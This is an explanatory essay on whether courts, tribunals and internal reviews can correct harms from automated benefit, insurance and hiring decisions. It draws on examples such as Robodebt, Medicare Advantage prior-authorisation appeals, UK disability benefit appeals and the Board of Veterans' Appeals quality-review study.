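# Can courts keep up with harms from automated and AI decisions?

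## What would it mean for courts to keep pace with automated decisions?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Some systems apply rules that a programmer wrote, such as stopping a benefit when income passes a certain figure. Others use machine learning, in which the software derives rules from large amounts of past data. Governments use these systems to set benefits and choose whom to investigate, and companies use them to approve medical care and screen job applicants. A fault in one system can wrong thousands of people before anybody notices. Those people mostly have the same legal remedies as someone wronged by a careless clerk, and lawyers disagree about whether those remedies, especially lawsuits, can correct mistakes as fast as software makes them.

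*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a twenty-seven-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities who relied on Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Her budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. In health insurance, a program may predict how many days of nursing care a patient will need after an operation, and the insurer may stop paying on the predicted day. In hiring, an employer may buy software that scores applications and never look at the ones below a cut-off.

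The deployer is the agency or company that uses a system on people, and is often a different organisation from the developer that built the software. This matters in a dispute because the deployer may be unable to explain the result while the developer keeps how the system works a trade secret.

Writers disagree about how much the term covers. The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, includes even a computerised decision tree that guides an official through the stages of a case. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts only software that effectively replaces human judgment. The words "largely determines" set a definition between these two, under which a decision is still automated if an official approves whatever the software recommends.

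An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. Someone who asks an agent to find cheaper car insurance may discover that it has compared offers, cancelled the old policy and bought a new one. An automated decision system normally produces a result that the affected person can identify and dispute, but any of an agent's actions may have caused the harm, and the person harmed may never have dealt with the deployer.

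### Five routes to a remedy

The ordinary legal routes remain open when a decision is made using software. *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), which compares how different countries would treat the same hypothetical refusal of a payment, makes this point about both fixed rules and machine learning. The availability of these routes does not establish what each can achieve.

The cheapest form of review is internal reconsideration by the organisation that made the decision. The affected person usually has only to ask. A reviewer can quickly correct a wrong date or a missing document, but works for that organisation, generally applies the same rules and may well run the same software. In many benefit systems, claimants must also complete this step before they can appeal. In Australia, for example, the tribunal will not hear a welfare claimant's case until the internal review is finished. The department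 aims to finish within 49 days, but Carney reports that it can take much longer.

In a merits appeal, a tribunal or official decides the case afresh on the facts. Members of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal stand in for the original decision-maker and seek the "correct or preferable" outcome, and in social security cases the appeal is free. This is probably the most complete remedy for the individual. But the tribunal rules on one person's case, and it normally applies lawful government policy as it stands. It also needs a "decision" to review, which Australian courts have generally read as the final outcome of a process, so the scores and flags a system generates along the way tend not to be reviewable. These appeals exist mainly against public bodies, so a rejected job applicant rarely has one.

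Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully. In England, as Sales explains, the judge asks whether the procedure was fair, the body stayed within its legal powers and the result fell within the range of reasonable responses, but does not typically ask whether the decision was the best one. Hearings rely on written evidence, and claimants rarely obtain the other side's documents, so they depend on the public body's duty of candour to explain the relevant facts fully. A claimant must normally start within three months. American courts apply a comparable test and must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", but the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, points out that a model's stated reason for a result may not be its actual reason, which leaves the judge little to assess. If the claimant wins, the court usually annuls the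 decision and the agency decides again, perhaps with the same result.

Software can also limit what a judge sees. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* uses a claims tool at the US Social Security Administration as its example. If a mandatory tool never offers officials a line of analysis that the law allows, that analysis never appears in the file, and a reviewing court has no reason to ask why it is missing.

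Anyone who can prove that a defendant breached a legal duty and caused a loss can sue for damages, whether the defendant is a company or a government. These suits are the main route to real compensation, but they are slow and expensive, so a person who has lost a few hundred dollars will seldom find a lawyer willing to bring one. Class actions exist partly to solve that problem. They let one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if the court first certifies the class, meaning that it accepts the claims as alike enough to try together. Class actions usually result in money, and a deployer can often pay without admitting that anything was wrong with the software.

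All five routes are forms of ex post redress, which begins after the harm and only if somebody starts it. Ex ante redress is a route to correction that someone designs and funds before the system starts making decisions. Examples are a compensation fund and a duty of own-motion correction, which requires the deployer or a watchdog to find and repair every affected case without waiting for claims. The impact assessments that European data protection law requires for high-risk processing are not redress, because they aim to prevent faults and provide no remedy to people whom a fault has already harmed. Some arrangements fall between ex post and ex ante redress. Since 2024 the president of the Australian tribunal has had to report systemic problems that surface in appeals, and a department that receives such a referral has three months to say what it has done. This procedure is set up in advance,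 but it still depends on someone appealing, and Carney notes that nothing guarantees a repair.

### Why scale changes the kind of problem

Careless officials make different mistakes in different cases. One might misread a payslip and another might be harsh on a Friday afternoon, so a person who gets a bad official today may get a better one next month. A faulty rule treats the same kind of person wrongly every time. This is called a systemic error, meaning one fault that produces the same kind of wrong decision in many cases.

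When employers share the same software, a good applicant can be far more likely to be rejected everywhere, even if the software makes no more mistakes than human recruiters do. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten employers, each with a recruiter who independently rejects one good applicant in five by mistake. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten instead use the same software, with the same error rate, that chance rises to one in five. The real gap is smaller, because human recruiters share training and prejudices and their mistakes overlap, but it runs in the same direction.

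*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) distinguishes two ways that scale can matter. Under "scale is more", harm grows with the amount of an activity but remains the same kind of harm. Under "scale is different", new kinds of effect appear beyond some level. The paper compares this to herd immunity, which appears only once enough people are immune, so having four-fifths of that number immune does not produce four-fifths of the effect.

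They describe four ways in which scale can alter a problem. It can affect people who had no part in the original dealing, as when data about some customers is used to make predictions about others. It can create a problem that did not exist in small numbers. Here they rely on Katherine Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that one employer's arbitrary choice is of little moral concern, but an arbitrary choice built into widely used software shuts the same people out repeatedly. Scale can also undermine the assumption that a harm is too trivial to warrant legal action. And it can make some remedies useless, because a right that serves a single complainant well may do little when millions of people each have to exercise it.

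McKenna and Hartzog argue that class actions respond only to "scale is more", because a class action adds up its members' losses and need not address effects on anyone else. They suggest that an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, may suit some problems better because it can protect people the system has yet to judge. They also point to a rule of US tort law that bars claims for purely financial loss. Judges justify the rule partly by the fear of unmanageable liability, so one way the law has dealt with very large numbers of victims is to deny liability altogether. The rule matters here because many victims of automated decisions lose only money.

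McKenna and Hartzog argue from examples, many of them about privacy, facial recognition and misinformation, and do not measure how often automated decisions cause a new kind of harm. A wrongful benefit debt looks mostly like "scale is more", because each household loses its own money and many households are affected. Hiring software that many employers share fits "scale is different" much better. Speed matters in both settings. According to Carney, Australian officials raised about 20,000 welfare debts a year by hand, while Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme that replaced the manual process, raised 20,000 a week.

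Uniformity also has an advantage, because a single change to an automated system can end a fault for everyone, which isn't possible with a thousand careless officials. But someone has to find the fault first, and Sales observes that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has produced enough decisions for a pattern to emerge.

### Two starting positions

People who trust the courts base their argument on that uniformity. If one rule produced every decision, a judge who finds the rule unlawful in one person's case has in effect found it unlawful in all of them, and a public body that obeys the law has to stop using it. Their model case is from Houston, where the school district rated its teachers with a private company's secret algorithm. Twelve teachers lost their jobs as a result, and a group of teachers challenged the algorithm in court. Experts with access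 to the source code concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to verify their own scores. The federal court wrote that in such a case "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy", and the parties settled a few months later. Katyal concludes that without a court the injustice would never have come to light.

On this view, the law already has most of the tools it needs. Sales suggests that judges could group claims about the same algorithm behind a pilot case, make the authority explain how its system works, and relax the three-month limit. Sales went further in an earlier lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), raising the possibility of presuming a decision unlawful when the authority cannot explain it.

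The opposing position is that courts deciding case by case cannot match the volume of automated decisions, however good the judges are. Some of Sales's own points support it. He says that English administrative law rests mainly on individual justice and that the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining together the claims that arise from one algorithm. He is wary of judges reviewing whole systems for a general risk of unfairness, which the UK Supreme Court refused to do in 2021. He also finds it hard to name a case in which a court granted a remedy it expected to cause chaos, which suggests that a claimant who wants ten years of past decisions reopened would struggle.

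The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a commentary on US benefit systems, argues that legal protections work only when somebody brings a case, and that the poor, sick and disabled people whom these systems harm most are the least able to bring one. In Robodebt, according to Carney, about one wrong decision in 2,000 reached outside review.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts may not issue injunctions broader than the parties before them need for complete relief. It left open class-wide injunctions and orders that set aside entire agency actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found that 14 of the 34 nationwide injunctions it had counted against the second Trump administration were still in force a year later, and that courts had issued such orders in 16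 further cases. These findings aren't specific to software, but they suggest that a single lawsuit can still protect people who never joined it, though in fewer ways than before.

The two sides agree that a court can declare a rule unlawful, and neither proposes a million hearings. They disagree about what happens, after the judgment, to the people who did not sue and to the software.

### Four measures

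The question "did the courts work?" is therefore too blunt. A lawyer who cites Houston and a critic who cites the one in 2,000 can both be right, because the lawyer is counting systems stopped and the critic is counting people helped.

The correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that are eventually corrected. It is easy to confuse with the success rate on appeal. If a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions, 100 of the people affected appeal and 60 of them win, the success rate is 60 per cent and the correction rate is 0.6 per cent. The correction rate is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many decisions were wrong, including those that nobody contested.

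The time until the fault is stopped runs from the first wrong decision to the day the deployer stops applying the faulty rule. An English claimant has three months just to start a judicial review. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 debts a week, a system could issue another 260,000 debts in that time.

People harmed by a wrong decision can receive a new decision, a refund, or compensation for what the error led to, such as an eviction. Someone who gets a full refund three years after an agency wrongly took her money has not recovered everything she lost.

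Compensation doesn't ensure that a system is repaired, since a deployer can pay its victims and keep the software. A ruling against one deployer also may not stop others from using it. A legal-aid lawyer successfully challenged an Arkansas algorithm that cut people's home care, yet *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reported that New York officials were still using it. Repairing a system can also conflict with acting quickly. Sales thinks that courts may have to devise orders that spare an expensive and generally effective system and give the authority time to fix it, and the system may go on making decisions in the meantime.

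## How many wrongly treated people reach a court or tribunal?

People drop out at every stage of the ordinary routes to a remedy. A wronged person has to learn of the decision, suspect an error, find a body that will hear the complaint, afford the challenge, and persist if the first answer is no. Anyone who wants to contest the software, and not only its result, must also know that software was involved.

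As an invented example, suppose a benefits system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 4 per cent wrong, always to the claimant's disadvantage, which wrongs 40,000 people. Half of them find out that something went wrong, and a tenth of that half, 2,000 people, appeal. If 70 per cent of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 1,400 decisions, a correction rate of 3.5 per cent.

The correction rate is the product of three shares: the half who find out, the tenth of these who appeal and the 70 per cent of appellants who win. Better judging can improve only the last. Even if all 2,000 appellants won, the correction rate would be only 5 per cent. A letter telling all 40,000 people about the error would raise the rate to 7 per cent, if a tenth still appealed and 70 per cent of appellants still won.

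If a judge decides 500 cases a year, 2,000 appeals need 4 judges and 40,000 need 80. A tribunal with four judges could therefore have no backlog while 95 per cent of wrongly treated people never appealed. In practice it would need more judges, because people also appeal against correct decisions. If one in a hundred of the other 960,000 claimants appealed and lost, the tribunal would have 11,600 cases and need about 23 judges. The success rate on appeal would drop from 70 to 12 per cent, but the correction rate would not change.

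### Where people drop out

Some people never learn that a system has assessed them. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* (Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, 2020) describes the Gangs Matrix, a London police database that graded suspected gang members red, amber or green for the risk they posed. The police did not tell people they were on it, so someone might find out only through its effects, such as being stopped and searched.

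Others learn the result but have no reason to suspect a mistake. When EU citizens applied to stay in the UK after Brexit, Home Office software searched tax and benefit records for proof of continuous residence and returned a pass, a partial pass or a fail. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the Home Office did not tell applicants what the search had found, and it did not keep records of the checks, so nobody could audit them. If the software failed to match an applicant's records, the applicant would have seen the same result as someone with a real gap in residence.

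British decision letters also tend not to mention software. Mia Leslie of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity that investigates government use of automation, has described how the charity looks for signs of it. Staff search official guidance for phrases such as "decision support" and notice when a department decides more cases than its employees could plausibly have handled. Public bodies write impact assessments for many systems but have no general duty to publish them. They often refuse freedom of information requests or release heavily redacted documents, and a request for a client's personal data produces information about that client alone. Even when a request succeeds, the information can go out of date. LAG, a British publisher for legal aid lawyers, describes a case in which this happened to hard-won information about human checks after an internal procedure changed.

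Since February 2026, UK law has required organisations to tell people about significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The duty does not cover decisions in which an official has meaningful involvement (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still found, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It also warned that gaps between regulators would leave some people with no redress.

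Not knowing about the software matters less in a merits appeal. A woman wrongly refused benefits can show that she qualifies without knowing how the decision was made. But if she wins, she and the tribunal may not realise that the same fault has affected thousands of others.

Leslie (2024) reports in *AI and automation* that even people who know about the software are often unwilling to sue, because litigation is long and burdensome and because they depend on the authority for their income or their right to remain. I know of no statistics on how many people drop out at these early stages, since an agency can count its appeals but has no list of people who never thought of appealing.

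Records are better for the later stages. For the British disability benefit described in the next part, people must ask for a reconsideration before they can appeal. The department changed its decision in 16 per cent of completed reconsiderations, and 34 per cent went on to an appeal. Even if every appeal came from the 84 per cent whose decisions did not change, about six in ten of that group did not appeal. Some of them presumably accepted the decision.

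### Appeal rates in two large systems

Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to the public Medicare programme for older and disabled Americans. Its insurers require patients to get approval before many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, analyses the insurers' returns to the government. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. That is about 380,000 refusals reversed at least in part, and 3.6 million that nobody appealed against. The share appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health.

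Patients here are fairly well placed to appeal, because they know that the insurer has refused their treatment and a doctor can appeal for them. These figures don't measure court cases, because the first appeal goes back to the insurer, and any case it refuses again goes automatically to an independent reviewer. They also cover every refusal, whether made by software or a person.

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps British people with the extra costs of disability and long-term illness. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tracks its PIP decisions through reconsideration and appeal, and the table compares the results from its *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) with the American ones. Officials decide PIP claims after a health assessment, so the series is evidence of how often benefit claimants appeal but does not count automated errors.

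| | Decisions counted | Share appealed | Success rate | Share of all counted decisions reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million refusals | 11.5% | 80.7% | about 9% |
| PIP first decisions, 2021–25 | 3.6 million awards and refusals | 7% | 65% of cases heard | 3% |
| PIP award reviews, 2021–25 | 2.6 million reviews | 4% | 80% of cases heard | 1% |

The first two rows look further apart than they are, because the American row counts only refusals, while the PIP row counts all first decisions, 54 per cent of which were awards. If every PIP appellant had been refused outright, about 15 per cent of refusals would have led to an appeal, but the true figure is lower because people also appeal for a larger award. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) gives the same 3 per cent for first decisions up to March 2026.

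Tribunal hearings also account for less than half of the PIP decisions that changed. The DWP changed some at reconsideration and conceded 19 per cent of appeals against first decisions before a hearing. Together with the tribunal's reversals, these figures suggest that roughly 7 per cent of first decisions changed at some stage. Both systems did far better than Robodebt, in which about one wrong decision in 2,000 reached outside review.

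### Why the success rate does not give the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so if insurers reverse four in five of the refusals that patients appeal, it doesn't follow that four in five of all refusals are wrong. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long patients will need nursing care, have made a similar inference. Someone with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal than someone whose request was weak, or someone with an equally strong case who was too ill to pursue it.

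The 2024 figures are compatible with almost any error rate. Assuming every appeal reached the right answer, about 9 per cent of refusals were wrong if all the unappealed ones were correct, and about 98 per cent if none were. The share of wrong refusals corrected on appeal is also uncertain. It would be 11.5 per cent if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, and about 21 per cent if they were wrong half as often.

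Appeal decisions can be wrong, and a reversal does not necessarily mean that the first decision was careless. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked documents justifying the treatment, which the doctor then supplied on appeal. The reviewer's incentives also matter. In traditional Medicare, patients and providers appealed against only 6.4 per cent of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals, so a low appeal rate does not always go with a high success rate.

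The newest American figures, for 2025, have the same limits. They also cannot be used to work out what share of patients appealed, because the rules behind them do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in the individual plans sold on the federal marketplace. Government inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may look harder at appeals because an independent reviewer will see any they reject. The 67 per cent is not directly comparable with the 80.7 per cent for 2024, since it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests.

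Measuring an error rate requires reopening a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody disputed. The sample should also include decisions in the claimant's favour, because people rarely appeal when they receive money they should not have.

### What a claimant has to prove

A challenge to the system itself usually means judicial review, where the difficulty is getting evidence. Tomlinson and colleagues give three reasons why outsiders cannot see how a system works. An authority or its supplier may hide the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the rules. The workings may be available only as code, which few lawyers can read. Or the model may be so complex that even its designers cannot fully explain a result. All three can apply at once, and a court order for disclosure solves only the first.

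English courts also make it hard to prove that a whole system is unfair. In *Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a judge must look at the full run of cases, that a claimant must show more than the possibility of some aberrant decisions, and that the unfairness must be inherent in the system. In the invented benefits system, a claimant knows about her own case, but the authority can reply that 96 decisions in 100 are correct and hers was an isolated error. To show that one rule caused all the errors, she needs records of other people's cases, which the authority holds.

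A claimant has few ways to get the evidence she needs, and authorities do not always meet their duty of candour. In a 2018 case about child asylum seekers, the Court of Appeal found that the Home Office's failure to disclose evidence had effectively misled the High Court, though not necessarily in bad faith. Researchers can test some websites by sending them large numbers of invented queries, but doing that to a benefits office would mean submitting false claims. Experts are expensive, and the three-month limit for bringing a claim may run out before a claimant knows enough to tell whether she has a case.

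Courts have sometimes required public bodies to disclose or explain their automated tools. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a ruling that the Legal Aid Agency had to disclose the calculator it used to set lawyers' fees, and another that a London council had to explain the mathematical tool behind a disabled person's care budget. In a third case, the Court of Appeal held that a drug company was entitled to a working copy of the model a health body had used to judge its product. But in all three cases, the claimant already knew that the tool existed. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that judges could demand less proof from claimants when a system is more opaque, and make the authority produce evidence about its own software, which it can collect far more easily.

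### Whether a few test cases are enough

The small number of people who reach a tribunal matters less when one case corrects a system for everyone, as sometimes happens. In 2017 the High Court struck down a rule that restricted PIP for people with psychological distress, in a case brought by a claimant known as RF. The judge criticised the DWP for having no proper research to support the rule. The government chose not to appeal and announced a review of about 1.6 million benefit claims, from which it expected some 220,000 people to gain. Most of those people never had to find a lawyer. The 220,000 is about twice the number of people who won at tribunal hearings against first PIP decisions in the five years to 2025.

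RF's lawyers could read the rule they were challenging because it was in published regulations, but people affected by a hidden scoring rule cannot. The Public Law Project keeps a public register of the automated tools it has discovered in British government, which listed 55 by 2025. The register is incomplete because it contains only the tools that somebody managed to find. The project's researchers complain of a lack of judicial scrutiny and have begun to map the judicial reviews that concern automation, so there is not yet a reliable count of cases to compare with the 55 tools.

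Judicial review also handles few cases. Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026) reports 1,300 applications on all subjects between April and June, 400 of them against the Home Office. Only 12 of those 400 had so far received permission to go to a full hearing. By comparison, the DWP made an average of about 180,000 first decisions on PIP every quarter over the previous five years. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has concluded that judicial review "is not well-suited to scrutinising decisions made using ADM" (automated decision-making).

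Test cases therefore depend on organisations that can look for a pattern of wrong decisions and pay for the lawsuit. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed Australian public interest litigators, activists and scholars. They argue that enforcing existing law will have to be part of the response to automated decisions because new regulation faces political resistance. This supports funding test cases, though funding doesn't guarantee that one will reach judgment.

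Authorities can also prevent a judgment by conceding early. Leslie reports that many clients have their immediate problem resolved before a claim begins, which leaves a potentially unlawful system running. Clients have little reason to refuse such a resolution. In the invented example, the authority could concede all 2,000 appeals, never face a ruling on its software, and leave 38,000 wrong decisions in place.

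## What happens to accuracy when tribunals decide cases by the hundred thousand?

If everyone wronged by an automated system appealed, tribunals would have to decide cases almost as fast as agencies produce them. Three American bodies already handle roughly that volume. Administrative law judges at the Social Security Administration hear appeals from people who were refused disability benefits. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether people may stay in the country. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears from veterans whose claims, mostly for disability compensation, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has denied. Human officials made most of the decisions under appeal, so these bodies provide evidence of how much volume case-by-case judging can handle, but little evidence of how often software errs.

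### Caseloads, waiting times and differences between judges

According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, in 2013 Social Security judges decided 629,337 disability claims, immigration judges completed 253,942 matters and the Board disposed of 41,910 cases. The average Social Security judge decided nearly 540 cases, or more than two every working day. That leaves less than four hours per case to read a medical file, hold a hearing and reach a decision, although staff help with the writing. The average immigration judge dealt with more than 1,000 people, spending about two hours on each.

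The number of people waiting for a Social Security hearing fell from more than a million in early 2017 to fewer than 300,000 in 2024, partly because fewer people were applying for benefits. The number of pending immigration court cases rose from about 350,000 in 2013 to about 3.4 million in late 2025.

Veterans have waited longest. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) put the average time to resolve a disputed claim at seven years. VA's inspector general estimated that 7 per cent of the cases the department counted as "resolved" in one quarter of 2016 had ended because the veteran died waiting. A new appeals process took effect in 2019, and waits at the Board of Veterans' Appeals itself are shorter than that but still far beyond its targets. In *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (2026), Hennings, a former Board judge who now represents veterans,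 reports that appeals in 2024 took an average of 866 days on the existing file, against a target of 365, and 1,089 days with a hearing, against a target of 730. Roughly 200,000 appeals were waiting in 2025, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *HR 3835 Appeals Efficiency Act*.

Outcomes also depend on who decides. In *How Much of What Quality?*, a 1980 comment on Social Security hearings, Mashaw noted that judges' award rates varied widely and that federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the refusals that claimants appealed to them. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. If the two judges had a similar mix of cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 applicants in every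 100, and unless the law allows both answers, one of them was wrong each time. The gap shows that a hearing before an independent judge, the remedy most lawyers would ask for, can itself produce errors on a large scale, although these two judges are the extremes and the gap doesn't show which of them was nearer the truth.

### A lottery inside the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Agencies have long known this, and many have set up quality assurance programmes, in which staff check a share of decisions for mistakes. Hardly anyone had tested whether the checks work until a group of legal scholars obtained the Board's internal data. Their paper *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) covers the statistics, and *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) adds interviews with officials and a history of quality assurance at three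 federal agencies. Ames, who had run the Board's Office of Quality Review, told Stanford News that he had found it hard "to shake the suspicion that our work was not benefiting veterans".

The programme began in 1998. The Board picked about one draft decision in twenty at random, and a team of full-time staff attorneys, whom the scholars describe as an elite group, read each one for legal errors. If they found an error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went to the veteran. The Board wanted to measure its own accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that veterans appealed and that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, the federal court above the Board, reversed or sent back.

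Because the attorneys reviewed drafts chosen at random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions were otherwise alike on average, and any later difference between the two groups could be credited to the review. If the attorneys had chosen drafts that looked doubtful, those drafts might have fared badly in court however well the attorneys did their work. The scholars compared how often veterans appealed and how often the court sent the decision back in each group, across nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016.

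The study found no appreciable difference on either measure. Its sample was so large that it would probably have detected a worthwhile effect, so this is much stronger evidence than a small trial that finds nothing.

Ames and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two aims. The Board reported its "accuracy rate" to Congress every year, at between 91 and 95 per cent, and strict reviewers would have lowered it. They argue that the programme served to reassure Congress and other overseers by making the Board's decisions appear accurate. Reviewers counted only indisputable defects as errors. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

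That last figure is not an error rate for the whole Board, just as the insurers' 80.7 per cent was not an error rate for all their refusals. Most cases come back because the Board explained its decision badly, and Hennings cites research by Ridgway and Ames showing that the Board often reaches the same result again with better reasons. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed drafts does not have this weakness, because cases were assigned to the two groups at random.

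However, the reviewers passed more than nine in ten drafts, so they gave judges a reason to change only the remainder, and the judges could ignore the memoranda. The programme therefore could not have changed the overall figures much. The study is good evidence that a lenient check by colleagues achieves nothing, but weaker evidence about a strict one.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court case that gave welfare recipients a hearing before their benefits stop, rested on the idea that court-like procedure makes decisions accurate. Federal agencies now use much of that procedure and decide more cases than all the regular federal courts combined, but Ames and colleagues conclude that many agencies are still not accurate enough. They doubt that judges can fix this from outside or that agencies will fix it alone, and propose a mix of court intervention, oversight by interested groups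 and internal management.

### Accuracy as a management problem

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, had proposed the management part in 1974 in *The Management Side of Due Process*. He argued that appeals are a poor way to keep a benefits system accurate, because they miss most errors and a successful appeal corrects one case without fixing the cause of the mistake. He wanted the agency itself to take responsibility for the error rate. It would check a sample of all its decisions, trace the errors to a form, an instruction or a badly trained office, change that, and then sample again to see whether the change had worked.

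By 1980 he could point to a weak version of this at Social Security. Reviewers noted only relatively clear errors and, to avoid delay, looked at cases too late to correct a mistaken award. He thought this review far too modest for a system whose statistics might strike a neutral observer as "wildly out of control".

The arithmetic of sampling is simple, and a real example from the Board shows it. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body that works for Congress, reports that in the 2022 financial year the Board's reviewers read 1,779 randomly chosen drafts under the new appeals process and found errors in 144. The estimated error rate is

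144 ÷ 1,779 = 8.1 per cent.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different number. The usual allowance for this is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where *p* is the estimated rate and *n* is the size of the sample. Here it comes to about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6.8 and 9.4 per cent. (The factor 1.96 sets the width so that about 95 samples in 100 would produce a range containing the true rate.) The Board made 23,529 decisions of this kind that year, which gives roughly 1,600 to 2,200 with errors. GAO's own calculation is 1,620 to 2,220, though judges may have corrected some of them before the decisions went out.

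The number of decisions in a system has little effect on how precisely a sample can estimate its errors. The invented benefits system in the last section makes a million decisions a year and gets 4 per cent wrong. A sample of the same size, 1,779 files, would contain about 71 errors and give an estimate of 31,000 to 49,000 errors a year. The sample would be smaller than the 2,000 appeals the system's tribunal receives.

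Sampling is bad at finding rare faults. If a faulty rule wronged 500 people out of the million, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that the sample included none of them, so a small group that the software treats badly needs its own sample. The result also depends on what the checkers count as an error. Under the Board's standard, a majority of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree that a mistake was "undebatable", so the rate was misleading even though the random draw was sound.

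### What the Board has changed since

GAO found in 2023 that one official calculated the Board's accuracy rate, that nobody checked the calculations, and that the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined. The Board also did not know whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers pointed out. The most common error, 31 per cent of the total over three years, was sending a case back to the benefits office when the law did not allow it, which created extra work for both the Board and the office.

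GAO made four recommendations. By 2024 the Board had assigned more than one official to the calculation and required judges to answer each memorandum in writing and say whether they were fixing the error. It also said that it would study the causes of common mistakes. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in that year's updates. The Board rejected the recommendation to study how consistently its judges decide, arguing that judges must be independent and that outcomes should vary with the facts. The argument has some merit, since two veterans with the same injury can have very different records. But measuring the variation would not force any judge to change a decision, and without measuring it nobody can tell how much of it comes from the facts.

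The reported error rate has improved. In the 2024 financial year, according to Hennings, reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, or 4.4 per cent. The court still sends back about 80 per cent of the decisions appealed to it, much as before. Veterans appeal 8 or 9 per cent of the Board's decisions, so the court returns 6 or 7 per cent of all of them. Even if every unappealed decision were perfect, the court would be finding fault with a larger share of decisions than the reviewers do. Part of the gap comes from the court's stricter demands on reasoning, but the reviewers' lower rate is still odd because their check is supposed to cover all decisions.

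### A court orders an agency to catch up

Courts can also act on the delay. Congress gave the judges who hear Medicare appeals 90 days to decide a case. In 2013 they issued 79,377 decisions while 384,151 new appeals arrived. At that rate, deciding that year's appeals would have taken almost five years. Many came from hospitals disputing the findings of private auditors, whom Medicare paid a share of the money they recovered. The American Hospital Association sued in 2014 to make the Department of Health and Human Services meet the deadline.

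The trial judge, James Boasberg, dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in Washington revived it in *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (2016). That December, Boasberg ordered the department to cut the backlog by 30 per cent within about a year, by 60 per cent by the end of 2018 and by 90 per cent by the end of 2019, and to clear it by the end of 2020. The department replied that it could not lawfully do this because it could not afford enough judges and would have to settle doubtful claims in bulk to clear them. In August 2017 the appeals court set the order aside, holding that Boasberg first had to decide whether the department could lawfully comply.

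In March 2018 Congress gave the hearings office $182.3 million for the year, about $75 million more than before. With that money, the department forecast that it could clear the backlog by 2022. In November 2018 Judge Boasberg ordered it to do so. The department had to cut the starting total of 426,594 appeals by 19 per cent by the end of the 2019 financial year, 49 per cent by 2020 and 75 per cent by 2021, and clear the rest in 2022. It kept to the timetable and had cleared nearly the whole backlog by the last deadline.

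People who trust the courts can fairly count this as a success, because the lawsuit kept alive a statutory duty that the department had been ignoring, and regular reports to a judge made it harder to slip back. It is less clear how much the court's orders achieved. The first, made before the money came, lasted eight months, and the second required little more than the department had already said it could do. The queue also shrank for reasons unrelated to judging, as Medicare reined in its auditors and offered to settle, at one stage paying hospitals 68 per cent of the value of disputed claims. A flat-rate settlement removes claims from the queue without anyone finding out which were valid.

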